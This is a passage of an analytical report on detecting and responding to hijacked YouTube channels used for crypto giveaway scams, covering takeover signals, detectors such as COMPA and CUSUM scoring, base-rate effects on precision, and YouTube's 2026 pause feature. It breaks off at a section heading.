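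No risk assessment or audit from 2025 or 2026 is known to give audience figures for hijacked accounts. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), published as a "non-confidential version", responds to auditors' recommendations on recommender transparency and risk assessment, but it is organized by article of the law, not by type of harm. Regulators have focused on other risks, and the European Board for Digital Services' second annual report on systemic risks (2026) emphasizes the protection of minors.

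The reliability of what platforms report is often doubted. Audits could test whether the published figures are right, and *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the audit reports of nineteen large platforms and search engines. But the figures needed to tell whether recommender systems amplify AI-generated fraud on hijacked accounts are not public.

Article 40 is the most promising route because it gives researchers access to a platform's internal data. A national regulator must approve them, and their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. Researchers could ask YouTube for a table of channels it had restored after a hijacking, with the time of the first suspicious login, the start and end of each scam stream, and its views by traffic source. They could calculate the recommended share directly from this table. The amplification ratio would be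 harder to get because it requires a comparison with new accounts or an experiment, and the right to data doesn't let researchers require a platform to run an experiment.

The Commission has begun to enforce some of these duties. In early 2026 it was still investigating TikTok's recommender systems and the data access TikTok gives researchers, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Commission has also ruled that X's paid blue checkmark misled users and made them more likely to be defrauded. Neither case is about hijacked accounts, though the reasoning about the checkmark would apply to a badge that stays on a stolen channel.

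Platforms can object to a data request if it would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The security objection is reasonable for some data, such as which logins YouTube considers suspicious, because thieves would learn which ones to avoid. The objection is much weaker for totals and delays, because anyone who regularly hijacks channels already knows how long the streams last and how many viewers they get.

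## Signals that an account has changed hands

The third premise of the ranking argument is that the platform does not detect a takeover before the fraud goes out. This is not inevitable, because YouTube's own systems carry out each step of the takeover before viewers see the result. A thief who turns a gaming channel into "Tesla" has to get into the account, change the name and set up a broadcast. The premise can still be true if these steps look too much like what honest owners do, or if YouTube examines them too late.

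After a hijacking, a YouTube channel's owner can open a cleanup tool in YouTube Studio. According to Google, it lists "unusual activities" on the channel so that the owner can mark each change as authorized or not. Google says hijackers most often change a channel's uploads, its name and branding, and the list of people with access to it. Since YouTube's software can list these changes afterwards, it could in principle score them for signs of hijacking as they happen. The owners' answers would help train it, although they come only from people who got their accounts back. Google does not mention using the answers this way.

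### What the platform could notice

The possible signals differ in who can see them and in whether they arrive before anyone has watched the fraud.

| Signal | Examples | Who can see it | Before anyone watches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | New device, session or location; new people with access | Only the platform | Yes |
| Identity | New name, handle, picture or banner | Anyone who remembers the old ones | Usually |
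| Catalogue | Many videos hidden or deleted at once | Anyone who knew the channel | Sometimes |
| Format | First livestream, closed chat | Anyone who knew the channel | Only the platform, during setup |
| Content | New topic, voice or language | Anyone | Title and thumbnail only |
| Destination | New link, QR code or wallet | Anyone | Links, but not codes inside a live video |
| Audience | Subscribers leave or report; unfamiliar viewers arrive | Mostly the platform | No |

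A thief who uses a stolen cookie never logs in, but the owner's session then appears on a second device, often in another country. *Social Media Identity Deception Detection* (Alharbi, Dong and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes accounts that a thief fully controls from accounts that the owner can still use. If the owner still has access, their phone and the thief's computer may both be active on the account at once, which is suspicious if only one person runs it.

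However, Google's *Recover a hacked YouTube channel* notes that it is common for a channel to have more than one manager. It also tells owners who have recovered a channel that it's "not always possible" for Google to determine whether the hijacker is gone. If Google can't always tell the intruder from the owner even with the owner's help, an unfamiliar login is unlikely to be enough on its own to show that a channel has changed hands. Google also limits support to hijackings from the past nine months because of its data retention policy, so if a channel has been idle for years, YouTube may no longer have an old login to compare with the new one.

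A channel's new name can be more revealing than the change itself, because honest owners rename their channels for many reasons but few need a name that imitates Tesla's. In January 2024, Bitdefender published the names it had seen most often on hijacked channels. "Tesla US" was the most common, with 239 cases, followed by "MicroStrategy US" with 158. Another 32 channels used "Tesla Official" with a capital I in place of each lowercase L, which most viewers would not notice.

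Hiding the old videos is stronger evidence of a takeover than a rename, but less dependable. In the takeover that Bitdefender observed in progress, the hijackers hid the videos only after the broadcast had started. In other cases they never hid them, or YouTube banned the channel first.

A restricted chat is a weak signal. Scammers limit the chat to selected members or long-standing subscribers so that nobody can warn other viewers, but honest creators also do this to keep out spam. A new link is a more useful signal because a scam needs some way to collect the money. The link may appear only as a QR code in the video, but Liu's team could read the codes from two-second samples. YouTube receives every frame, so it could presumably check a stream within seconds of its start.

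Signals from the audience always come too late to prevent the first views. They are also ambiguous, because a sudden crowd of unfamiliar viewers could mean bots or an honest video that has gone viral.

Third parties can monitor some of these signals. According to BetaNews' *Bitdefender launches new protection solution for YouTubers*, Bitdefender's service for creators watches for mass deletion of videos and changes to the channel's name, profile and description, then alerts the owner. Such an alert would have reached the owner of Linus Tech Tips in the middle of the night.

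### COMPA, a detector from 2013

COMPA, first published in 2013, is the best-documented system for detecting account takeovers from behavior. Its designers tested it on Twitter and Facebook posts that are now at least 15 years old. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) describes an extended version.

COMPA relies on people's habits. It collects an account's past messages, of which it needs at least ten, and builds a behavioral profile from seven features:

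- the hour of posting
- the app that sent the message
- the language
- the topic, judged by hashtags
- the web domains in any links
- the users whom the message addresses
- whether those users belong to the same local network, a feature that only Facebook had

COMPA gives each feature of a new message an anomaly score from 0 (normal) to 1 (highly unusual). Suppose someone has written 12 posts in English and 9 in German, an average of 10.5 per language. Another post in English scores 0 for language, because the number of English posts is above the average. A post in Russian scores 1, because the account has never used Russian. A post in German scores 1 minus German's share of the posts, or about 0.57.

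Links, hashtags and mentions need a different rule because many posts have none. For links, a familiar domain scores 0, and an unfamiliar one scores the share of past posts that contained no link. A link to a new site therefore scores high on an account that never posts links and low on one that posts them often.

COMPA multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and flags the message if the total is above a threshold. The designers calculated the Twitter weights from 5,236 labeled tweets, 94 of them malicious. The sending app had by far the largest weight, at 3.3, compared with 0.58 for the language and 0.39 for the topic.

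Egele and colleagues then tried the system on messages from 64,368 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, and it flagged 4% of the accounts. Nearly all of these presumably belonged to honest people who had bought a new phone or found a new interest. The researchers considered this rate far too high for practical use.

COMPA looks for campaigns because thieves often post the same message from many accounts. It groups messages from the same hour that share four consecutive words or a similar link, then checks how many in each group depart from their own accounts' profiles. If that share exceeds a threshold, COMPA marks every account in the group as compromised. The threshold is 77% for a group of 10 messages and 32% for a group of 100, and it never goes below 10%. Popular apps that post near-identical messages for their users, such as Nike+, would trigger many false alarms, so COMPA has a rule for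 ignoring them.

The designers ran COMPA on 1.4 billion tweets from May to August 2011 and on 106 million Facebook posts from 2007 to 2009. They reported 383,613 compromised accounts on Twitter and 11,087 on Facebook. These totals exclude false positives, which made up just under 4% of the accounts COMPA flagged. The Twitter total is the sum of the accounts found through similar wording and those found through similar links, so it may count some accounts twice. The designers estimated that COMPA missed about 4% of compromised accounts.

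A 4% error rate among random messages is very different from a 4% error rate among flagged accounts. If COMPA wrongly flagged 4% of all ordinary messages, false alarms would vastly outnumber thefts, whereas a 4% error rate among flagged accounts means 96% precision. Grouping similar messages reduces false alarms because many people change their habits on any given day, but few of them post the same sentence when they do.

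Egele and colleagues also examined 78 Twitter accounts of well-known companies and news organizations to see whether COMPA could protect them without grouping. For 28 of the accounts, none of the latest 100 messages departed from the account's profile. *The Guardian*'s account had 47 that did, and Twitter's own had 46. The researchers suspected that several people shared the accounts with many such messages. Many large YouTube channels are also run by several people.

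COMPA detected four known takeovers of prominent accounts, but this is limited evidence of its accuracy because its designers set the detection threshold to catch those four. In one of them, in April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press account to report an explosion at the White House. The post came from Twitter's website, though the agency normally used an app called SocialFlow, and it lacked the usual link.

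In July 2013, the restaurant chain Chipotle posted twelve odd messages to fake a hack of its own account. News sites believed it, but the detection system COMPA raised no alarm. It found only one departure from the account's usual behavior, the absence of mentions of other users. Three days later, Chipotle admitted that it had staged the episode for publicity.

Grouping similar streams would suit the detection of giveaway scams on YouTube. In Techopedia's *YouTube Deepfake and AI Crypto Scams Take $600K*, a Bitdefender analyst said that most of the malicious streams shared details such as the title, description and thumbnail. She said there were hundreds of streams a day, although Bitdefender's published counts suggest about 20 to 25. At the lower rate, a one-hour window would rarely hold more than two or three streams, so YouTube would have to compare each new stream with those from previous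 days or weeks. The first stream in a campaign would still have nothing to match, and scammers can now use AI to create a new title and thumbnail for every channel.

### Newer detectors

Researchers have since paid more attention to writing style. *Identifying Compromised Accounts on Social Media Using Statistical Text Analysis* (Seyler, Li and Zhai, 2018) builds statistical models of owners' and attackers' language and trains a classifier on the similarity between them. *Compromised account detection using authorship verification* (2022) uses a neural network to predict whether two posts have the same author, without a profile of the account's behavior. Either method could respond to a single new post, whereas COMPA needs several posts to form a group.

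The most recent work uses embeddings from large language models. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A model can be trained to give similar numbers to texts by the same author, whatever their topic. Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, trained a model this way and combined it with an older one, DeBERTa. A small neural network then compares neighboring sentences and predicts whether the author has changed between them. The researchers name account takeover as one use for the technique.

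The researchers tested the combined system on documents stitched together from the work of several people. They measured F1, which combines precision with the share of real author changes that the system finds. On the easy task in the 2026 validation set, where a change of author usually brings a change of topic, the system scored a perfect 1.0. On the medium and hard tasks, where the topic stays the same, it scored 0.72 and 0.77. These scores may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the decision threshold that gave the best result on the same data.

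A fake Tesla event on a gaming channel resembles the easy task because the subject changes, and YouTube hardly needs a language model to notice it. A scam that keeps to the channel's usual subject, as in the Input Output Group case, resembles the harder tasks. YouTube would have more text to work with than Sung's team, which compared adjacent sentences, because it could compare a whole transcript with years of earlier ones. But scripts, guest speakers and AI dubbing also change how channels that haven't been hijacked sound.

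Other methods look for the moment when an account's timeline changes. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes StyloCPA, a system that searches a user's posts for sudden shifts in sentence structure or predictability. Such a shift could mean that the account has been sold or that a machine has started writing for it.

Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, measured how much accounts' behavior varied, ignoring what they said. They turned each account's activity into a string of letters, such as T for a post and r for a repost, with dots for long pauses. They then cut the string into short segments and calculated how much each one differed from what came before. Most differences for human accounts were between 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some bots barely changed, while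 others changed drastically, possibly because their operators had given them a new purpose.

A classifier that used only these differences reached an F1 of 0.86 on about 75,000 accounts. Botometer, an established bot detector with more than 1,000 inputs, reached 0.92. Change is therefore a good signal given how few inputs it needs, but the researchers tested it on bots and influence operations, not on stolen accounts. They also required at least 20 posts from each account, and a hijacker may broadcast only once. YouTube could get around this minimum by counting renames, hidden videos and new settings as actions, since a thief performs several of them within minutes.

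### Adding up weak signals

Someone has to decide when several mildly suspicious events amount to an alarm. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard rule for this. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 as a way to notice when a production process had started to go wrong. It keeps a running total S for each account and updates it after every event:

S = max(0, previous S + log-likelihood ratio)

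The likelihood ratio is how many times as common an event is on newly stolen channels as on channels that their owners still control. CUSUM adds the natural logarithm of this ratio to a running total, S. If a rename is 7.4 times as common on stolen channels, it adds about 2. An event that is equally common on both adds nothing, and an event more typical of owners, such as another video about the usual game, reduces the total. The system raises an alarm when S goes above a threshold h.

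The CUSUM score S cannot fall below zero, so a channel's good record does not protect a thief who takes it over. Without that limit, 500 ordinary videos worth −0.1 each would leave the channel at −50, and the thief's uploads would have to add more than 50 before the total became positive. Unlike CUSUM, even a reputation score that discounts old behavior lets an established channel's good record offset some of what the thief does.

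Suppose h is 7 and the platform has calculated values of 2 for a rename, 4 for hiding most of the videos, 1.5 for a first livestream, 1 for a closed chat, 2 for a new link and 3 for a session on an unfamiliar device. These invented numbers show how much the order and choice of events matter.

| What the thief does, in order | S after each step | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Renames, hides videos, starts the stream | 2, 6, 7.5 | As the stream starts |
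| Renames, starts the stream, hides videos | 2, 3.5, 7.5 | Minutes into the stream |
| Renames, closes the chat, adds a link, starts the stream | 2, 3, 5, 6.5 | None |
| The same, with the unfamiliar device counted | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9.5 | Before the stream |

The second row roughly follows the order of events in the takeover that Bitdefender watched. In the third, the thief avoids the alarm by leaving the old videos in place. Only the platform could produce the fourth row, because nobody else knows which device the thief is using. So the third premise doesn't have to hold for an ordinary rebranding scam. The platform can have enough evidence before the broadcast if it combines what it knows about the login with what it can see on the channel. It is unclear whether YouTube does this, since Rao found that the company had not explained which activity triggers its new pauses.

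Lowering h to 5 would catch the thief in the first row as soon as the videos disappeared, but it would also flag every honest owner who renames a channel and hides its old videos on the same day. Adding the two values is a little misleading because it treats a rename and a mass hiding as independent evidence. An owner who starts afresh is likely to do both, so the pair should count for less than 6.

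### Most alarms would be false

A detector that classifies almost every channel correctly can still be wrong about most of the channels it flags, because hijackings are rare. Suppose a platform has 10 million active channels, thieves take over 100 each day, and the detector catches 95 of those. The share of its flags that are correct then depends almost entirely on how often it flags the other 9,999,900 channels.

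| Daily false-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 90% |

The top row uses the rate at which COMPA flagged random messages and assumes that every channel posts once a day. Even at a rate of 0.1%, only one alarm in about 106 would be a real takeover. An honest channel would also have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm each year if false alarms fell at random. They probably would not, because a channel with five managers who travel a lot would get far more than its share.

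The assumption of 100 takeovers a day may be too high. Bitdefender's count for 2024 averages about 25 malicious livestreams a day, though it surely missed some, and thieves also use stolen channels for other things. With 25 takeovers a day, precision at a false-positive rate of 0.001% would fall from 49% to 19%.

In the CUSUM example, a threshold of 7 corresponds to evidence that is about 1,100 times as likely after a takeover as before one. But if one channel in 100,000 is stolen on a given day, that evidence raises the probability of a takeover to only about 1%. S would have to be about 11.5 to reach even odds, and it did not get that high for any of the four thieves in the table.

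A platform can raise precision by checking only the channels where something relevant has just happened, such as a name change. Suppose 10,000 channels change their names each day, including 90 of the day's 100 stolen channels. A second test that catches 95% of thefts and wrongly flags 1% of honest owners would then produce about 86 correct alarms and 99 false ones, a precision of 46%. That is almost as high as the precision of the detector with a false-positive rate of 0.001%, even though the second test's false-positive rate is a thousand times higher. However, the platform would never examine the ten stolen channels that kept their names, as the football channel Los Displicentes did when it was taken over.

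Whether 46% is good enough depends on what the platform does with an alarm. About a hundred false alarms a day across 10 million channels would be acceptable if the platform only asks owners to confirm their identity, but intolerable if it deletes their channels.

### Honest rebrands and sold channels

CUSUM can usually separate a gradual rebrand from a theft. If each ordinary video subtracts 0.5, the effect of a rename wears off after four videos, so an owner who changes the name in March and hides the old videos in May never gets near the threshold. An owner who changes the name, hides the old videos and runs a first livestream in one afternoon scores 7.5, the same as the thief.

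YouTube has recently given owners a reason to empty their channels. *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a test announced in October for channels that face termination for spam. Eligible creators have 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos, but they can unlock the channel immediately by deleting all their uploads. They keep their subscribers, their handle and their place in the program that pays creators. YouTube could ignore mass deletion on channels in the test, but outside monitors don't know which channels those are and would have to treat mass deletion as a weaker signal than before.

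*Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2020) defines a change to an account as misleading if the account takes on a new identity or purpose and people can no longer tell from its profile what it used to be. The @POTUS account, for example, passes to each new US president without misleading anyone. The paper's classifier compared old and new snapshots of Twitter profiles and flagged about 106,000 accounts that might have been repurposed in a misleading way. Many repurposed accounts had gone quiet for a while or deleted their old posts before the change.

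The definition doesn't match hijacking exactly. It leaves out the hackers who renamed Burger King's account "McDonald's", because they wrote in the profile that McDonald's had just bought it, and it includes an owner who quietly turns a page about cats into one about fitness. The definition does suggest that disclosing the old name is a signal thieves would find hard to fake. An honest creator can write "formerly Champs Network" in the new description, but someone running a fake Tesla event would give the scam away by writing something similar.

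Elmas and colleagues noted that Facebook kept a log of a Page's old names and told followers about name changes, and that Reddit did not let users change account names. They found no such countermeasures on YouTube or Twitter at the time.

When somebody sells a channel, an alarm can correctly detect the new operator even though no theft occurred. This is a false alarm if the platform wants to return stolen channels to their owners, but it is useful if the platform wants to know how far to trust the channel's old record. Sales could account for a good share of all alarms. In a study covering about six months, Cuevas and colleagues found 1,024 repurposed channels that had been listed on a single marketplace, or roughly six a day.

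An owner who rents out a channel and plays the scammer's video from their own computer triggers none of the login signals. In the CUSUM example, an owner who left the old videos visible would score 6.5 and avoid an alarm.

### Thieves who imitate the owner

Egele and colleagues, who designed COMPA, recognized that an attacker could evade it by imitating the account's owner. The attacker would have to learn when the owner usually posts, in which language, through which app and about what. They thought that collecting this information would take considerable time and computing power, and that platforms' limits on automated collection would slow it down. Both obstacles have shrunk. A thief who controls a YouTube channel already has its whole archive. An AI model can summarize the owner's habits from the transcripts in minutes and then write a script in the same style, and cloning the owner's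 voice takes little additional effort.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, measured how this kind of imitation affects detectors that rely on post text, using 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, 43% of them bots. One classifier used only the text of a post and the profile, while another used only the account's history, including its age, follower counts and posting frequency. Katyal then rewrote the bots' posts to resemble human ones in their use of links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters.

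The text classifier's score fell from 0.84 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The history classifier stayed at 0.98. When Katyal replaced the text measurements themselves with typical human values, the text classifier scored 0.47, worse than guessing. These were simple edits made without a language model, so a real imitator could probably weaken the text classifier more than the first experiment suggests.

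Katyal concludes that platforms should rely mainly on account history to find bots, but this could make hijacked accounts harder to detect. An old account with many followers looks human to the history classifier because a human built it, and a thief who steals the password also gets the history and followers. Katyal acknowledges the problem and suggests that the useful signal on a stolen account is a break in its behavior, but the study did not test this.

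Imitating the owner also limits which scams a thief can run. A fake Tesla broadcast on a gaming channel needs a new name, subject and face, all of which are signals that the account has changed hands. A thief who wants to avoid those signals has to give up the Tesla scam for one that suits the channel's usual subject and audience. But those viewers may trust the owner more than they trust Elon Musk.

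The thief's device is harder to disguise than the script, because a thief who copies the owner's cookie is still using a different computer. A thief could instead keep control of the owner's computer and work from there, so that the activity came from a familiar device and address. The owner's usual software can also help reveal a thief. Egele and colleagues pointed out that Chipotle ran its account almost entirely through one management app, so a convincing impostor would have needed access to that app as well.

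A thief running a giveaway scam also has to tell people where to send their money. The thief can copy the owner's face, voice and vocabulary, but the wallet address will be new to the channel. An unfamiliar payment address and an unfamiliar device together would be good grounds for suspicion even if everything else matched, though creators often link to new sponsors.

Some fraudulent posts contain no link or request. Hackers posted a false report of this kind from the Associated Press account, and it briefly wiped about $136 billion off the US stock market. A false announcement on the SEC's account in 2024 likewise moved the price of bitcoin. If a thief wrote such a message in the owner's style and posted it at the owner's usual hour, the platform would have little evidence of the takeover except the login.

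## What platforms can do when they suspect a takeover

The detectors described so far can estimate the probability that a channel has been hijacked, but can seldom confirm it. A platform that waits until it is sure will act too late to stop a two-hour scam, but deleting every suspected channel would mostly punish honest owners. The responses in between differ in how much they reduce a thief's gains and how much they harm innocent owners.

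### YouTube's pause

On October 21, 2026, YouTube announced that it would automatically pause some of a channel's features when it detects unusual or unauthorized activity. According to Rijo, nobody can do these five things on a paused channel:

- upload or update videos, including short clips
- switch a private video to unlisted or public
- start a livestream
- create playlists or add videos to them
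- upload custom thumbnails

YouTube may also make some recent videos private. The restrictions apply to the whole channel, so the owner and managers lose the same features as the suspected intruder. They see a banner about the pause in YouTube Studio or the app.

Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube adds temporary pause for hacked accounts*, quotes YouTube as saying that its security teams review the channel "typically within 24 hours". If they find the account is secure, YouTube restores all the features at once. If they confirm a break-in, the restrictions stay until the owner follows the recovery steps YouTube sends by email. Rao (2026), in *YouTube will temporarily pause some features for hacked accounts*, adds that the pause does not affect the channel's monetization and that viewers can still watch its existing videos.

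The pause targets the part of a takeover that makes money. It also protects the owner, because YouTube may terminate a channel over a hijacker's broadcasts, as it did with Linus Tech Tips.

Rijo points out that neither of YouTube's two documents mentions changes to the channel's name, picture or banner, the deletion of videos, comment moderation or email settings. YouTube's announcement introduces the five blocked actions with the word "including", so there may be others, but the help page presents them as the full list. Renaming a channel "Tesla" does little for a scammer who can't stream, but if the thief can still delete videos, the owner could lose years of work during the review.

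The list covers starting a stream but does not mention streams already running. If a pause does not stop a broadcast already under way, the scam could continue until the stream next restarts, which in the Champs Network case would have been up to two hours later.

The published rules don't mention ranking either. This matters mainly after a pause, since during one the channel has nothing new to recommend. An owner who has rented out the channel can tell reviewers that everything is in order, and the next stream would then start with all of the channel's old advantages.

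It is too early to judge the results. Press coverage so far has mostly repeated the announcement, without figures for how many channels YouTube has paused or how many of those were stolen. News reports have not mentioned creators paused by mistake, but that could mean either that the detector is very accurate or that it hardly ever triggers. The fake Tesla event that Coinbase reported in November can't show whether the pause works, because it took place on October 15, six days before YouTube's announcement.

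### Checks before the broadcast

A website can ask logged-in users to prove who they are again before a risky action. YouTube could do this before a channel changes its name or starts its first livestream. This would stop a thief who had only copied a session cookie. YouTube tells creators that they can use a passkey to "verify it's you when you make sensitive changes", but does not specify which changes count as sensitive.

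The check would take an honest owner about a minute. If 10,000 channels change their names each day, as in the earlier example, their owners would spend 167 hours a day on it, worth $5,000 at 50 cents a minute. Thieves control 90 of those channels. If the check stopped half of them, and each would otherwise have taken in $934, the average for a scam stream in Liu and colleagues' data, it would prevent about $42,000 in losses a day.

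Some thieves would pass the check, because a fake login page that has already captured a password and a code can prompt the victim for another code. A passkey prevents this, but not every owner has one. An owner who has rented out the channel would also pass the check.

A failed check is also evidence of a takeover. Suppose the other signals put the probability of a takeover at 1%, half of all thieves fail the check, and one owner in 100 fails it because of a lost phone. A failure then raises the probability to about 34%.

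Websites can also tie a session to one device, so that a copied cookie stops working elsewhere. Google has been developing such a system for Chrome, called Device Bound Session Credentials, since at least 2024. At login, the browser creates a pair of encryption keys and stores the private one in the computer's security chip if possible. The cookie expires after a short time, and the browser can renew it only by proving that it still has the private key, which it does without the owner noticing. A thief who loads the cookie on another computer cannot renew it, so the thief's session soon ends.

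This would undermine the method Google described in 2021, but not the fake login pages of 2026, because a thief who has the password starts a new session on their own device. It also would not stop malware that operates the owner's computer directly.

### Withholding recommendations

If YouTube cannot confirm who controls a channel before a stream begins, it could allow the stream but not recommend it. Subscribers and people with a link could still watch. X already has labels that hide a post from people who don't follow the account. According to YouTube's *Limited features for certain videos*, a video that comes close to breaking its rules stays online behind a warning message, without comments, likes, suggested videos or ads. The channel gets no strike, and its owner can appeal.

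In the earlier table of invented audience figures, the stolen channel's stream had 3,200 real viewers, 1,500 of them from recommendations. Withholding recommendations would leave 1,700 viewers, including 900 who found the stream through search. Since the fake Nvidia keynote appeared at the top of the search results, YouTube would probably want to withhold the stream from search too, which would leave 800.

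YouTube could instead reset the channel's credit, so that it still recommends the stream but treats the channel as new. In the same example, a new channel gets 300 viewers from recommendations, so a reset would remove 1,200 viewers rather than 1,500.

The difference could be much larger for a stream with many bots. The fake Tesla stream that Engadget covered in June 2024 displayed more than 30,000 viewers, which pushed it to the top of YouTube's "Live Now" recommendations. A new channel with the same number of apparent viewers might have got there as well, in which case a reset would not have kept the stream out of the recommendations. The channel also had the badge that YouTube gives to official music artists, which made Engadget suspect a hack, and a reset would at least have removed that badge.

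A permanent reset would be hard on theft victims, who would get back a channel with no standing. YouTube could avoid this by setting the old record aside and restoring it once the owner has confirmed their identity. This temporary reset would hurt a thief just as much, because a thief needs the channel's standing the same evening. Someone who planned to keep the channel, such as a buyer, would be better off with a temporary reset, so permanent resets make more sense against the trade in channels than against theft. However, they would also hurt the honest buyer of the cooking channel.

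When a channel changes its name and subject, YouTube could also tell subscribers its old name and stop sending them notifications until they choose to stay. Few people who subscribed for game trailers would choose to stay with a channel renamed "Tesla". But many subscribers would ignore the question, so honest creators who rebrand would lose part of their audience.

### How Google Search treats borrowed credit

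Google, which owns YouTube, already has rules against exploiting a previous owner's reputation in web search. A page's ranking depends partly on links from other sites, and those links still point to a domain after someone else buys it. In March 2024, Google added "expired domain abuse" to its spam policies, which it defines as buying a lapsed domain mainly to manipulate rankings with content of little value to users. One of its examples is a casino site on a domain that used to belong to an elementary school. Google can rank such sites lower or remove them from its results.

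A related rule covers "site reputation abuse", which is closer to renting out a channel. It applies when a site publishes third-party pages to exploit the site's own standing, such as payday loan reviews on an educational site. Google began enforcing the rule in May 2024. Some publishers argued that they closely supervised their partners' pages, but that November Google made clear that supervision did not exempt them.

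At the same time, Google described a method that does not depend on proving abuse. Its ranking systems try to recognize when a section of a site is very different from the rest, and then treat that section as a separate site. YouTube could similarly rank a fake Tesla event on a gaming channel as if it were on its own channel, without having to find out who controlled the account.

News publishers have objected that Google penalized legitimate business, such as product reviews and discount codes that help pay for their journalism. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Google was treating publishers unfairly. Google defended its policy as protection against spam. Part of the dispute is that Google sells advertising while also making rules that affect how other sites earn money. The same concern would apply to YouTube, where many creators have their own sponsors.

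Google's expired-domain rule also depends on judging intent. Google allows people to build a useful new site on an old domain, so it has to tell those people apart from spammers. YouTube would face the same problem with buyers of old channels.

The comparison is weakest on speed. A spam page can earn money for months, so it still helps if Google finds it after a week. A giveaway scam works too quickly for that, so YouTube would have to recognize the mismatch as the stream started. Creators also change their subject far more often than elementary school websites become casino sites, so a strict rule would affect more honest people on YouTube.

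Cuevas and colleagues found no sign of such a rule in their data on channels that changed identity in late 2024 and early 2025.

### Deleting every video and keeping the subscribers

Oberoi described a YouTube test in which owners facing termination for spam can save a channel by deleting every video. This could suit scammers, because the channel keeps its audience but not its record. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*, explains that owners cannot upload videos or post comments while the channel is locked. They can appeal, or they can edit or remove only the offending videos and wait for YouTube's review. If YouTube rejects the changes, they can still delete everything before the 30 days are up. If they do nothing, YouTube terminates the channel.

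This is much more generous than the option YouTube introduced in October 2025, which lets some creators request a new channel a year after YouTube terminated the old one. It could save the business of a creator who has spent years building an audience.

Google Search's rule on expired domains takes away the old site's standing, which is what the new operator wants. In the YouTube test, the operator gives up the old videos but keeps the subscribers. Someone who bought a channel to publish spam may not care about the old videos, and many hijackers hide or delete them anyway.

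A thief who still controlled a channel might also be able to unlock it this way, and the real owner would lose the archive. Neither Hutchinson nor Oberoi mentions an exception for hijacked channels, though YouTube may not consider them eligible. YouTube could reduce the risk without harming honest owners by asking for a passkey before it deletes everything, or by keeping the videos for a few weeks in case someone reports a theft.

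### When a suspicion justifies a pause

Suppose a platform puts the probability that a thief controls a channel at p. If it pauses an honest channel, the owner loses C. If it leaves a stolen one alone, victims lose L, the amount that a pause would have saved. On average, a pause does more good than harm when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranged, this gives

p > C / (C + L)

If a day without uploads costs $200, an invented figure, and a stream would make the average $934, the platform should pause the channel when the probability of a takeover is above about 18%. For a $50,000 stream like the one on Champs Network, the threshold is only 0.4%. The table also includes a hobbyist who would lose $5 and a large channel that would lose $10,000 because of a sponsored launch that day.

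| Cost to an honest owner | Threshold for a $934 stream | Threshold for a $50,000 stream |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| $200 | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| $10,000 | 91.5% | 16.7% |

The earlier detector examples show how demanding these thresholds are. At a daily false-positive rate of 0.1%, only 0.9% of alarms were correct. Pausing every flagged channel would cost 10,000 honest owners a total of $2 million a day and save victims at most $89,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the owners' losses fall to $20,000 for the same benefit. The test limited to recently renamed channels had a precision of 46%, which is also high enough.

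The probability of a takeover passes 18% when the CUSUM score reaches about 10, and 0.4% when it reaches about 6. None of the four invented thieves reached 10. All of them passed 6, although one passed it only after the stream had started. The honest owner who renamed a channel, hid the videos and went live in one afternoon scored 7.5, so a platform that used the lower threshold would also have paused that owner.

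The platform cannot use the lower threshold for every channel, because it doesn't know in advance which streams will make $50,000, and the $934 average already includes the rare large takings. To use the lower threshold, the platform needs a reason to expect a large loss, such as a channel renaming itself "Tesla" on the day of a real Tesla event. The platform can also update its estimate of the loss during a broadcast. At 19 cents a view, a stream on course for 100,000 views would bring in about $19,000, which lowers the threshold to about 1%. Bots would inflate that estimate, but buying more of them would only make a pause more likely.

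L should also include what the owner loses in a real takeover. If cleaning up after a scam costs the owner $1,000, the threshold for an average stream falls from 18% to about 9%. But L is smaller if the victims find the same scam elsewhere. Infoblox's *No, Elon Musk was not in the US presidential debate* describes a looped Musk deepfake, built around the debate between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, that ran on several channels at once, some hijacked and others fake Tesla channels. Pausing one of them would probably have sent some of its viewers to the others.

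The same formula works for other responses if L is the part of the loss that each one prevents. The costs below are invented. The audience shares come from the earlier example, except that the fresh login is assumed to stop half of all thieves.

| Response | Loss prevented on a $934 stream | Cost to an honest owner | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh login | $467 | $1 | 0.2% |
| Withhold recommendations for a day | $438 | $50 | 10% |
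| Pause | $934 | $200 | 18% |
| Permanently reset ranking credit | $350 | $1,000 | 74% |
| Terminate the channel | $934 | $5,000 | 84% |

Pausing a channel stops the immediate scam at least as quickly as terminating it, so a platform has little reason to terminate a channel on suspicion alone. When the probability of a takeover is 1%, a pause would do more harm than good, but a fresh login is a small enough burden to require. If the person fails the login, the probability rises to about 34% and a pause becomes worthwhile. Requiring a login first and pausing the channel if the person fails it therefore works better than using either measure alone.

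The formula weights creators' and scam victims' losses equally, dollar for dollar, but YouTube may not. Creators who lose a day of uploads know whom to blame and can complain to a large audience. Scam victims are scattered and may blame themselves. A platform that considered only its own interests would probably set its threshold too high.

The formula also raises a problem of fairness. A platform using it would pause a hobbyist on much weaker evidence than a large channel, because the hobbyist has less money at stake. Hobbyists might reasonably object to being interrupted more often for that reason.

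### Stopping the payment

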